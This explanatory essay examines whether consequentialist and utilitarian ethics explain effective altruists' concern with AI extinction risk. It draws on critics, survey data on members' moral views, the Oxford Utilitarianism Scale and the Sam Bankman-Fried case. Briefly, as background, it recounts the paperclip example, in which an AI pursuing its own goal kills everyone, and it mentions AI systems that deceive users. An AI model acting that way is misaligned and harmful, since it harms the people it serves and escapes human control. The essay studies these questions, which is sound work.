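# Whether consequentialist ethics explains effective altruists' focus on AI extinction risk

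## The claim and the terms it uses

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Many of them rank the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction among the world's most urgent problems. Critics often attribute this to utilitarian ethics. They argue that effective altruists count the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live, and that because future people could vastly outnumber people alive today, even a small risk of extinction would outweigh almost every other concern. Surveys find that most effective altruists are consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians, but this doesn't establish that consequentialism explains their focus on AI. Whether it does depends partly on how the terms are defined, and people in this debate use them in different ways.

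The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill named the movement in 2011, two years after they founded Giving What We Can, an organisation that at first concentrated on global poverty. Much of the movement's work still addresses poverty. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for instance, looks for the charities that prevent the most deaths for the money. The movement now also focuses on AI. By 2022, its career-advice centre, 80,000 Hours, listed technical research on AI safety and work on AI governance as its top two careers, according to Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022).

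AI extinction risk is the risk that AI causes every human being to die. The concern is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in all or most domains, or a more capable successor, whose goals might differ from what people want. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) recounts the standard example, in which a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it.

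Existential risk is a wider idea than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, used it for any threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if it killed nobody. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, on Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would also have suffered an existential catastrophe. Journalists regularly confuse the two ideas, for example by reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century as the chance of extinction.

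### The critics' case

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, used to belong to the community that works on existential risk. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms. Together they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these movements share the hope that people will use technology to remake humanity and fill space with its descendants.

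In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between Gebru and Torres, Gebru recalls an acquaintance coming back from an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier. The acquaintance told her that if there was even a minuscule chance of a superintelligent machine wanting to destroy humanity, preventing it was the most important thing anyone could do, "because there will be so many people in the future". Torres compares the roughly 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty today with one estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the reachable universe. An altruist who wants to help as many people as possible, and who accepts that estimate, will give very little weight to people alive now. AGI then matters doubly, because it could either bring about that enormous future or prevent it.

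Torres argues that warnings like the Center for AI Safety's statement come mainly from the TESCREAL worldview, though not every signatory shares it. In the Wired article, Gebru focuses more on money, arguing that billionaires sympathetic to effective altruism have steered AI research towards preventing an imagined apocalypse and away from harms that AI does now. One of her examples is the AI company Anthropic, which had raised $704 million, most of it, she writes, from such donors.

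Torres makes two concessions in the Truthdig conversation that are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge. The first is that a person need not be a utilitarian to be an effective altruist, or even a longtermist, although utilitarianism has heavily influenced both groups. The second concerns the split between "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone unless its builders take great care, and "accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible. According to Torres, both camps hope for much the same future and differ mainly in how probable they think the disaster is. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan questions whether a label that covers them all is informative.

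Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they criticised their own field, the academic study of existential risk, rather than effective altruism as such. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, and that this approach rests on transhumanism (the view that moving beyond present human biology has value), total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. They present it as an ideal type, from which individual authors depart in various ways. Their chief complaint is that few people hold such views. Even among philosophers, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism in one survey they cite, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group still. Cremer and Kemp think many theories of value condemn extinction, but that most of those theories don't support the longtermist's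 concern with the deep future.

The philosopher Alice Crary made a recent version of the charge in an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary 2026). Crary traces effective altruism to consequentialism and longtermism to total utilitarianism, and argues that longtermist reasoning lets AI companies treat the damage they do today as a small sacrifice. Torres also makes a complaint that seems to conflict with this charge. According to Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, longtermists would not mind humans dying out so long as worthy machines replaced them.

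### Moral theories and related terms

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. If a lie spares a dying man distress and has no other effect, a consequentialist has no objection to it. *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism* (Brennan, writing as ozymandias, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for people who judge actions mainly by their effects on the world, and treats it as a matter of degree. Brennan contrasts this with keeping kosher, which Judaism requires whether or not it does the world any good. Brennan calls effective altruism consequentialist in this loose sense, but adds that most effective altruists think it wrong to murder an innocent person even when the benefit is certain, and that neither MacAskill nor Ord identifies as a utilitarian. On the strict definition, anyone who thinks such a murder wrong is not a consequentialist.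 When a survey asks people to pick a label, those who pick "consequentialist" may mean it in either sense.

Total utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, regardless of who they are or when they live. It ranks a population of 100 million people with one unit of wellbeing each (100 million in total) above a population of one million people with 90 units each (90 million in total), even if every life in the larger population is barely worth living. Philosophers call this result the Repugnant Conclusion, and Crary counts it against the longtermists.

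Deontologists believe that duties and rights require some acts and forbid others, even when violating them would do more good. On this view, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five people who would otherwise die. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. A villager could reject a principle that let a factory poison her well so that millions of shoppers each saved a few cents. On the usual contractualist view, the shoppers' savings cannot be added together to outweigh the harm to her, because each person's complaint must be considered separately. Virtue ethicists judge conduct by the character traits it expresses. Someone who races a car through a village at night is reckless, even if the street turns out to be empty.

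Expected value is a tool for decisions under uncertainty, and people of any moral outlook can use it. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results: p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … A one per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten for certain. Expected value becomes contentious when one of the values is enormous. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, on the assumption that humanity never leaves Earth. If extinction would prevent all those lives, then cutting its probability by one in a billion has an expected value of ten million lives.

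Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important consideration. A longtermist might fund research on preventing engineered pandemics rather than a hospital, because the research could affect every later generation. Kessler (2024) calls longtermism a radical branch of utilitarian philosophy, a stronger claim than Torres accepts. Torres also insists that longtermism differs from long-term thinking, and that anyone can worry about climate change or nuclear waste storage for the sake of future generations without feeling obliged to bring as many people as possible into existence.

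On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters morally only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, the child's missing happiness is no loss on this view, because nobody goes without it. A total utilitarian counts it as a loss. In the case of extinction, the person-affecting view still counts the deaths of some eight billion living people, but not the loss of the descendants they would have had.

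### What "drives" can mean

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) quotes Gebru and Torres's claim, from their joint paper, that these ideologies "drive the AGI race". Critics use the same verb for the fear of extinction. "Drive" has at least three meanings here, and a person could accept any one of them and deny the others.

In the logical sense, the claim is that nobody can justify the priority without the moral commitment. No survey can settle this, because it is a claim about arguments. One sound argument from other premises, such as the value of the lives of people now alive, would refute it. To defend it, a critic has to show that every such argument fails or implicitly relies on the interests of people not yet born. The critic also has to specify the commitment, since an argument might not need total utilitarianism but still need longtermism. The case that Gebru heard combined a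 tiny probability with a vast population, but the higher the probability, the fewer people the argument has to count. *Response to Torres the case against longtermism* uses this point, citing Ord's estimate of one in six as a reason to think that the case need not rest on tiny chances. That estimate covers every cause of existential catastrophe, though Ord considers AI the largest.

In the psychological sense, the claim is that individual effective altruists prioritize AI extinction risk because they are committed to consequentialism. Surveys and experiments can provide evidence about this, but the share of consequentialists in the movement is weak evidence. If seven in ten effective altruists are consequentialists, and so are seven in ten of those who put AI first, then a consequentialist member is no more likely than other members to put AI first. A researcher would need to compare members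 with different moral views, and ideally test whether changing someone's moral view changes their priority. Even a clear correlation between the two could arise because newcomers pick up both opinions from the same friends. Outsiders who share the fear are also relevant. Gebru says that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, did not belong to the TESCREAL movements, and she links Bengio's change of mind to conversations with the physicist Max Tegmark. Such conversations can spread a worry without the ethics that first accompanied it.

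In the historical sense, the claim is that a commitment to consequentialism produced the concern about AI extinction risk or its funding. Evidence for this would come from dates, letters and grant records. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had made $196 million in grants concerning potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. This shows that the movement's donors paid for the work, but not whether utilitarian reasoning led them to do so.

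The critics disagree about where the concern came from. Torres describes longtermism as what happens when effective altruists read some cosmology and notice how many people the universe could hold. Crary says the concern about AI came first. In her history, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, were discussing the dangers of AGI among transhumanists years before effective altruism had a name, and Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006. If she is right, effective altruists inherited the fear. Utilitarianism could still have shaped it early on, because Bostrom's 2003 article "Astronomical Waste" made a utilitarian case for putting the reduction of such risks first. The origin of the fear would not settle whether it is justified.

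### Caution and priority

It is also unclear which of two claims the commitment is supposed to lead people to accept. The caution claim is that nobody should carelessly build an AI that might kill everyone. The priority claim is that reducing this risk is among the best uses of an altruist's money or career. Someone can consistently accept the caution claim and reject the priority claim. For example, a nurse might vote for a law that forbids companies to release powerful AI systems until outside inspectors have tested them, but give a tenth of her salary to a charity that distributes malaria nets, because she knows what a net does and doubts that her donation would make any difference to AI. The priority claim needs further premises about how large the risk is, how much one more donation or career would reduce it, and how that benefit compares with what the nets achieve.

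Cremer and Kemp favour strong caution but doubt the usual ranking of causes. They want more caution about AGI than Ord, a longtermist, does. His book *The Precipice* names AI as the greatest existential risk of the coming century, but they complain that it recommends research on making AGI safe and passes over delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They also call the study of human extinction vital. Yet they question the evidence behind Ord's estimate for AI, and they object to a ranking, which they find in Bostrom's early work, that treats money spent on lesser catastrophes as largely wasted.

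## How many effective altruists are consequentialists

Most of the evidence on effective altruists' moral views comes from the Effective Altruism Survey, an online questionnaire that groups within the movement have run every year or two since 2014. Anyone who identifies as an effective altruist, however loosely, can take it. Several editions included a question about which moral theory respondents hold, and a large majority chose consequentialism every time.

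The first survey form offered consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and "other" as answers, according to Hurford, Reese and colleagues in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. The 2015 form split consequentialism into utilitarian and non-utilitarian kinds, and let people answer that they had no opinion or didn't know the terms. Katie Gertsch compared the 2015 shares with the 2017 results and found no noticeable change. The figure people now quote for the share of consequentialists, 80.7%, comes from Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*.

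| Year | Respondents | Consequentialist | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 69% | Other 20%, virtue ethics 5%, deontology 2%, no answer 4% |
| 2015 | 2,352 | 69% (utilitarian 56%, non-utilitarian 13%) | No opinion or unfamiliar with the terms 22%, virtue ethics 5%, deontology 3% |
| 2017 | 1,837 | About the same as in 2015 | About the same as in 2015 |
| 2019 | 2,513 | 80.7% | 19.3% combined |

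In 2019 most of the consequentialists were utilitarians. Panickssery writes in *Just say no to utilitarianism* that 70% of all respondents were utilitarians, which would leave about 11% for other kinds of consequentialism. The 70% figure is second-hand, and Panickssery says it isn't clear exactly what the question was.

The rise from 69% to 80.7% may reflect a change in the answer options rather than a change in people's views. The 2019 form had only four answers, apparently the two kinds of consequentialism plus deontology and virtue ethics, so people without a view had to pick a theory or skip the question. In 2015, such people made up 22% of the sample. Among the 2015 respondents who did choose a theory, about 90% were consequentialists (69 out of 77 percentage points), so by that measure the share fell to 80.7% in 2019.

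No later survey appears to have published an answer to the question. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, with 2,166 respondents, gives no result on moral theories, and neither does its *EA Survey 2018*, with 2,607. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (Moss and Sleegers, 2022) presented a shorter form for that year. When a reader asked for questions on moral views, Moss replied that earlier surveys had covered moral philosophy, metaethics and population ethics, but that every extra question affects how many people finish. The demographic results of the 2024 survey cover politics and diet but not moral theories. The 80.7% is therefore seven years old. Half of the 2019 respondents had been involved for three years or less, and if the membership has turned over at a similar rate since, many of today's effective altruists never answered the question.

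### Who takes the survey

Nobody has a list of effective altruists to sample from at random, and a survey of the general public would find very few. Moss describes a representative survey of about 6,000 Americans in which around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and no more than three seemed to have any real engagement with it. The Effective Altruism Survey instead recruits through newsletters, forums and friends, so it over-represents people who follow the movement's media.

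The organisers of the 2014 survey feared they had oversampled LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. If so, correcting for it would have changed the overall share of consequentialists by a few points at most. Hurford's team tracked which link each respondent had followed, and 72% of those who came through LessWrong were consequentialists, compared with 71% of those who came through the movement's main Facebook group and 63% of those the organisers had contacted personally. The organisers also wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group. More than nine in ten of the 28 who replied were consequentialists, though 28 replies are too few to prove anything.

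These checks can't account for people who never received a link to the survey, such as a donor who gives to GiveWell's charities every month but has never visited a forum. Hurford and colleagues couldn't get GiveWell to distribute the survey. If such donors think less about moral philosophy than forum readers do, the true share of consequentialists is lower than any published figure. The 80.7% is best read as describing engaged effective altruists in 2019.

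### Professional philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. On normative ethics, 30.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32.1% towards deontology and 37.0% towards virtue ethics, while 33.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Cremer and Kemp's lower figure for consequentialism, 23.6%, comes from the 2009 survey, which polled a different population.

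The two surveys differ too much to show that effective altruists are 2.6 times as likely as philosophers to be consequentialists (80.7% against 30.6%). The PhilPapers percentages add up to well over 100 because philosophers could endorse more than one theory, and only 21.4% endorsed consequentialism alone. Philosophers could also decline all three theories, and a third of them gave an answer of that kind. The effective altruists surveyed in 2019 were offered four labels and apparently no way to decline them all. Two of the labels were kinds of consequentialism, which may also have drawn in people who were unsure.

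A rough correction is to count only the philosophers who endorsed exactly one of the three theories. Of these, 32% chose consequentialism, which is still far below the 80.7% for effective altruists, so there is a real gap between the two groups, though its exact size is unknown. Professional philosophers also know what the terms mean, but respondents to the survey of effective altruists may not.

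### What the label can hide

When a reader asked Rethink Charity how it defined the moral views in the 2019 survey, the team replied that respondents had chosen from a preset list and that it wouldn't speak for how they understood the options. Philosophers don't agree on a definition either. Horta, O'Brien and Teran (2022) note in *The Definition of Consequentialism* that the word has several meanings, and that some disputes about it come from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. A respondent who would never kill one person to save five may still tick "consequentialism", meaning it in Brennan's loose sense.

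PhilPapers also asked about a case in which pushing a man off a footbridge would save five people on the track below. The simplest version of consequentialism requires pushing him, but only 22% of the philosophers said that one ought to, fewer than the 31% who accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. So at least some philosophers who accept or lean towards the theory don't accept one of its best-known implications.

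*What do staff at CEA believe?* reports an informal survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement's conferences and local groups. The survey was conducted at a staff retreat in 2023 or earlier, and 31 of around 40 people responded. Thirty answered the question on morality, for which they could select up to two descriptions. Ten called themselves "very consequentialist", and seven of these chose nothing else. Thirteen said they leaned consequentialist for decisions such as what their project should work on, but had "a more mundane approach to daily life". Nine chose a mix of consequentialism and other things. "Big fan of moral uncertainty" was also among the most popular answers.

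If a survey had offered only four labels, most of these people would probably have counted as consequentialists. Their more detailed answers weaken the inference that because most effective altruists are consequentialists, most would lie or steal for the greater good. The answers do less to weaken the critics' case about AI. Whether to work on AI or malaria is the kind of decision for which the thirteen said they leaned consequentialist, and how they treat their friends and colleagues has little bearing on it.

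Still, 26 respondents named AI as a key priority for the movement, so at least 16 of them had not called themselves very consequentialist. This shows that people can prioritize AI without being very consequentialist. But the sample was small and the survey offered many intermediate answers, so it doesn't show whether partial consequentialism is necessary.

### Moral uncertainty

MacAskill and Ord, the movement's two best-known founders, decline the utilitarian label, as Brennan notes. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when the harm would bring about the best outcome, a view no strict consequentialist could accept. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns people working on existential risk not to let the high stakes lead them to abandon their integrity, though a utilitarian could give the same advice for utilitarian reasons.

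Both men also argue that nobody should be certain of a moral theory. Their book with the philosopher Krister Bykvist, *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is about how to act when several theories seem plausible. When the theories' verdicts can be put on a common scale, the three philosophers recommend treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, by calculating an option's expected value across the theories, each weighted by its probability of being true.

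It might seem that someone who reasons this way is safe from the charge that utilitarianism drives their priorities. But suppose a donor thinks total utilitarianism has a 10% chance of being true and a person-affecting view a 90% chance. She can fund work on extinction risk or buy malaria nets. Total utilitarianism gives the first option a value of 1,000, because of all the future people at stake, and the second a value of 10. The person-affecting view gives them 5 and 10. Her totals are:

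- extinction risk: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5 = 104.5
- malaria nets: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

A donor can fund work on extinction risk because of utilitarianism even if she thinks the theory is probably false. She could then truthfully say in a survey that she isn't a utilitarian, even though utilitarianism determined her choice.

The example works only if the two theories share a scale, so that 1,000 on one means a hundred times as much as 10 on the other. Many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. For theories that can't be compared, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose procedures closer to voting, in which each theory has influence in proportion to its probability, however large the values it assigns. The donor would then buy the nets. So whether moral uncertainty reduces the influence of utilitarianism depends on how a person handles that uncertainty, which can't be learned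 from a survey answer such as "big fan of moral uncertainty".

### A utilitarian majority in a movement that doesn't require one

Defenders of effective altruism often point out that the movement has no moral creed, but critics can reply that its members still shape its character. On this view, if four in five members are consequentialists, consequentialist arguments will get a friendlier hearing, newcomers who dislike those arguments will drift away, and the organisations will hire from those who remain. The movement's early history offers some support for this view. According to Panickssery, the shortlist of names for what became the Centre for Effective Altruism apparently included "Effective Utilitarian Community".

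Panickssery rejects utilitarianism but thinks that effective altruism's usual conclusions fit most ordinary moral views. A commenter on the post disagrees and says that only utilitarianism could justify some features of the movement, including longtermism, concern for animals and the use of disability-adjusted life years. This measure adds the years people lose to early death to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity.

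The list overstates how much these positions depend on consequentialism. Another commenter points out that someone who prioritizes the worst off could use the same health measure and give more weight to gains for those people. Factory farming is also wrong under animal rights theories, which don't rely on adding up pleasure and pain. Longtermism is a better example, because the usual argument for it relies on how many people the future could hold.

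The important premise may be narrower than consequentialism, namely a view about how much future people matter. *Effective altruism and utilitarianism* distinguishes several ways of departing from the utilitarian view. If only people who already exist matter, charities that aim to improve the far future look much less promising. If future people matter but count for less, the ranking of charities may stay the same, depending on how large the discount is. Both consequentialists and deontologists could accept either of these views. A question about population ethics would therefore come closer to measuring the belief that critics blame than the survey's question on moral theory does.

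A consequentialist majority is evidently compatible with an emphasis on either poverty or AI risk, so the reply about majorities, though plausible, doesn't explain why some members put AI first and others don't. The 2014 respondents were already 69% consequentialist, and 579 of the 813 supported work on poverty, compared with 332 who supported work on AI risk. Hurford and colleagues had planned to test whether respondents' moral philosophy predicted which causes they supported, but they abandoned the plan because respondents could name several causes, which made the regressions hard to construct.

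## Helping impartially and harming for the greater good

Someone who picks "consequentialist" on a survey may hold one or both of two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is the attitude that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, however distant they are. Instrumental harm is the attitude that harming some people is acceptable when it benefits more people overall. Classical utilitarians accept both because they think only total wellbeing matters, but many other people accept one and reject the other. Critics of effective altruism object to both, but a person could neglect those suffering now without being willing to harm anyone.

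### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

For years, psychologists tested for utilitarian thinking with dilemmas like the one about pushing a man off a footbridge, which measure only people's acceptance of instrumental harm. Puzzlingly, people with psychopathic traits gave more "utilitarian" answers than others, even though they tend to show little concern for strangers. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, therefore developed the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, which measures both this attitude and impartial concern for others. They asked 11 moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer, to review 94 statements, and then gave a revised list of 77 to 960 members of the public. They dropped the statements that fitted poorly with the rest, which left nine.

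Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements measure impartial beneficence. One is that it is "morally wrong to keep money that one doesn't really need" if donating it would greatly help others. The other four are that people must give up a leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life, that they should feel obliged to donate a kidney, that they should care equally about everyone on the planet, and that failing to help someone is as wrong as harming them.

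The remaining four statements measure instrumental harm. According to one, "It is morally right to harm an innocent person" when this is necessary to help several others. According to the other three, it is acceptable to use political oppression temporarily if nothing else will secure people's wellbeing, to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, and to let innocent people die as collateral damage when this saves more lives overall. Each respondent's score on each of the two subscales is the average of their ratings.

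In the general public, the two scores have little to do with each other. Their correlation, which could range from −1 to 1, was 0.04 among the first 960 respondents and 0.14 in a new sample of 282. In the second sample, Kahane and colleagues also compared the scores with other traits and attitudes:

| Trait or attitude | Correlation with impartial beneficence | Correlation with instrumental harm |
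|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Identifying with all of humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Protecting the environment for future people | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| Donating a hypothetical $100 bonus | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |

The question about the environment comes closest of these to concern about extinction. People who scored high on impartial beneficence were slightly more likely to want to protect the environment for future people, and those who scored high on instrumental harm were less likely to. If people accepted instrumental harm out of concern for the greater good, we would expect them to care more about future people. Kahane and colleagues suspect that the instrumental harm subscale partly measures indifference to harm of any kind. Still, the correlations are small, and protecting the environment is not the same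 as preventing extinction.

These results may not apply to effective altruists. When the team gave the scale to 81 people who worked or studied in moral philosophy, the correlation between the two scores rose to 0.75. People who know moral theory apparently tend to accept both attitudes or reject both. Effective altruists who have read a lot of moral philosophy may resemble this group more than they resemble the public. Some of the 81 may have been effective altruists themselves, since the team recruited partly through the Centre for Effective Altruism's mailing list. In people who know moral theory, a high score for instrumental harm could reflect a theory they find convincing rather than a lack of empathy.

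### Effective altruists and organ donors

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic comparison of effective altruists' moral values with those of other people. The researchers surveyed 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public who resembled the two groups in age, gender and nationality. They recruited the effective altruists through channels such as the Effective Altruism Forum and Singer's Twitter account, and excluded 87 of the 206 who completed the survey for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another respondent.

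Both groups of altruists scored higher than the controls on impartial beneficence, and the effective altruists scored highest. Both groups also showed more moral concern for outsiders, stigmatized people and even villains than the controls did. The effective altruists showed less concern for friends and family than the other two groups, while the organ donors matched the controls.

The two groups of altruists differed sharply on instrumental harm. The effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the controls and 1.18 above the organ donors. If scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the average effective altruist is more accepting of instrumental harm than about 83% of the controls and 88% of the donors.

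These gaps don't measure how much harm effective altruists would accept. In Kahane's sample of 282, the average score was 3.31, with a standard deviation of 1.22. If Law's controls were similar, the effective altruists would average roughly 4.5, just above the midpoint of 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"). A strict utilitarian would presumably score close to 7.

The comparison on instrumental harm was exploratory, because Law and colleagues had not registered a prediction about it in advance. Exploratory findings are more often flukes, but a gap this large between groups of this size would almost never arise by chance. An earlier study they cite, Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom (2024), also found some evidence that people who had pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can were more accepting of instrumental harm. Gender can't explain much of the gap. Most of the effective altruists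 were men and most of the organ donors were women, but in Kahane's sample men scored only about 0.2 standard deviations above women.

Law and colleagues suggest that some effective altruists may have agreed with the harsher statements to signal that they are consequentialists, without intending to act on them. The survey didn't test whether anyone would harm people for the greater good. Even for impartial beneficence, people's answers didn't consistently match their behaviour. Effective altruists who scored higher on it were more favourable to helping distant people effectively, but they did not choose the more effective charity more often when real money was at stake, and they did not report giving or volunteering more.

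Other results also suggest that effective altruists don't think only about totals. They gave less weight than the controls to reciprocity, property rights and authority, but valued preventing harm about as much. Both groups of altruists scored lower than the controls on one measure of fairness, perhaps because it mixes equal treatment with rewarding people for their contributions. In all three groups, people who placed more value on group loyalty tended to be more favourable to helping strangers, contrary to Law and colleagues' prediction.

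Law and colleagues found that effective altruists are unusually impartial and unusually accepting of instrumental harm. None of the measures they report concerns AI or extinction, so their results don't show whether either attitude makes a person more likely to prioritize AI.

### Whether impartial beneficence is utilitarian

Effective altruists' high scores on impartial beneficence may not mean that they are utilitarians. Mihailov (2021) argues in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence* that followers of Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist, could score high too. Kant held that people should act only on principles that could be laws for every rational being. He concluded that everyone has a duty to help people in need because they are fellow human beings, whatever their nationality or relationship to the helper.

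Mihailov also points out that only one of the five statements, about caring equally for everyone on the planet, concerns impartiality. Three call for personal sacrifices, and one equates failing to help with harming. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* divides them the same way. None of the five requires people to maximize total wellbeing, which utilitarians demand but Kantians don't.

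The same is true of Singer's drowning child argument, which inspired much of effective altruism. If you walk past a pond where a child is drowning, you should pull the child out even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argues that you have the same duty to a distant child whom a donation could save. He assumes only that people should prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Mihailov thinks a Kantian can accept all of this.

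In Kahane's sample of moral philosophers, however, self-described Kantians had the lowest scores. Mihailov replies that many of them may have had a popular caricature of Kant in mind, and that seeing the statements about torture and oppression in the same questionnaire may have made non-utilitarians less willing to agree with the rest. He proposes asking experts on Kant to judge each statement about impartial beneficence separately. He shows that Kantians can consistently agree with these statements, but he has no data showing that they do.

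The other candidates include religious believers as well as Kantians. In a blog post, *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology*, Kahane and his co-authors mention forms of Christianity and Buddhism that teach concern for all of humanity, or all sentient beings, without condoning instrumental harm. In the sample of 282, people who were more religious scored slightly higher on impartial beneficence. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that someone cares about strangers than that they are a utilitarian.

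### Which attitude a concern with extinction needs

Suppose an engineer leaves a well-paid job to test whether AI systems deceive their users, because she thinks a deceptive system might one day kill everyone. Nearly all the people she hopes to protect are strangers, so impartial beneficence would help explain her choice. Instrumental harm would not, since her work doesn't hurt anyone.

The caution claim doesn't even require impartial beneficence. A father who cares only about his own children has reason to oppose a machine that might kill them. Impartial beneficence matters more for the priority claim. One person's donation changes the risk so little that the donor's own family gains almost nothing, so donating looks worthwhile only to someone who also counts the benefit to billions of strangers. A donation for malaria nets requires a similar concern for strangers.

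The scale doesn't measure concern for people who don't exist yet, which the longtermist argument depends on. Its statement about impartiality covers "all human beings on the planet", so someone with a person-affecting view could fully agree with it.

Instrumental harm becomes relevant when people choose how to reduce the risk. Bombing a data centre or defrauding investors to pay for research would harm innocent people, whereas campaigning for safety inspections need not. Two people can be equally worried about extinction and disagree about whether such harmful methods are acceptable. The disagreement need not be between a utilitarian and a deontologist, because extinction is among the worst possible outcomes, and Kahane and colleagues note that many non-utilitarians would accept severe harm to innocent people if the alternative were catastrophic.

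Crary's complaint that AI companies treat the damage they do today as a small sacrifice is about instrumental harm. The complaint that effective altruists fund AI safety when they could buy malaria nets is about failing to help. On most moral views, donors who help one group have not harmed the others they could have helped. But effective altruists who agree that failing to help is as wrong as harming can't use this defence. That statement is part of the impartial beneficence subscale, so neglect of present suffering can be harder to excuse in people who score high on it.

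### Sam Bankman-Fried

The best-known case of an effective altruist harming people on a large scale is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. By 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, he had become the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. FTX collapsed that November. A jury later convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison (Confino, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, 2024). A federal appeals court has since upheld the conviction (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

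In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism. Cowen then offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it if the second Earth really doubled the total value, and to keep playing double or nothing.

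Each round raises the expected value by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. But the chance that anything survives ten rounds is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 840. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin on the survival of life on Earth, according to a courtroom report in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

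The bet fits poorly with the claim that utilitarianism explains the fear of extinction. Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's most explicit utilitarians, and he was prepared to make extinction almost certain for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. His answer depended on both utilitarianism and risk neutrality, the policy of judging a gamble only by its expected value. His utilitarianism also didn't lead him to put AI first in the interview. When Cowen asked where he would give another million dollars, he chose pandemic preparedness, although his foundation also funded work on AI.

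People dispute whether his ethics led him to commit fraud. The strongest evidence that they did is the testimony of Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda. She told the jury that he considered himself a utilitarian, rejected the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing, and thought the only rule that mattered was to maximize utility. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the prosecution, which gave her a reason to blame him, but her account fits what he had said in public.

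Other evidence suggests more ordinary motives. According to Kaplan, Bankman-Fried knew that Alameda was spending customers' money on Bahamas real estate and political contributions as well as risky investments. Shortly after the collapse, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said a lot of it had been, though it isn't clear how much of his ethics he meant. Many people with no moral theory have also committed large frauds. Utilitarianism may have made his fraud easier to justify to himself, but one case can't show that he would have been honest without it.

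### Effective altruists' arguments against harmful means

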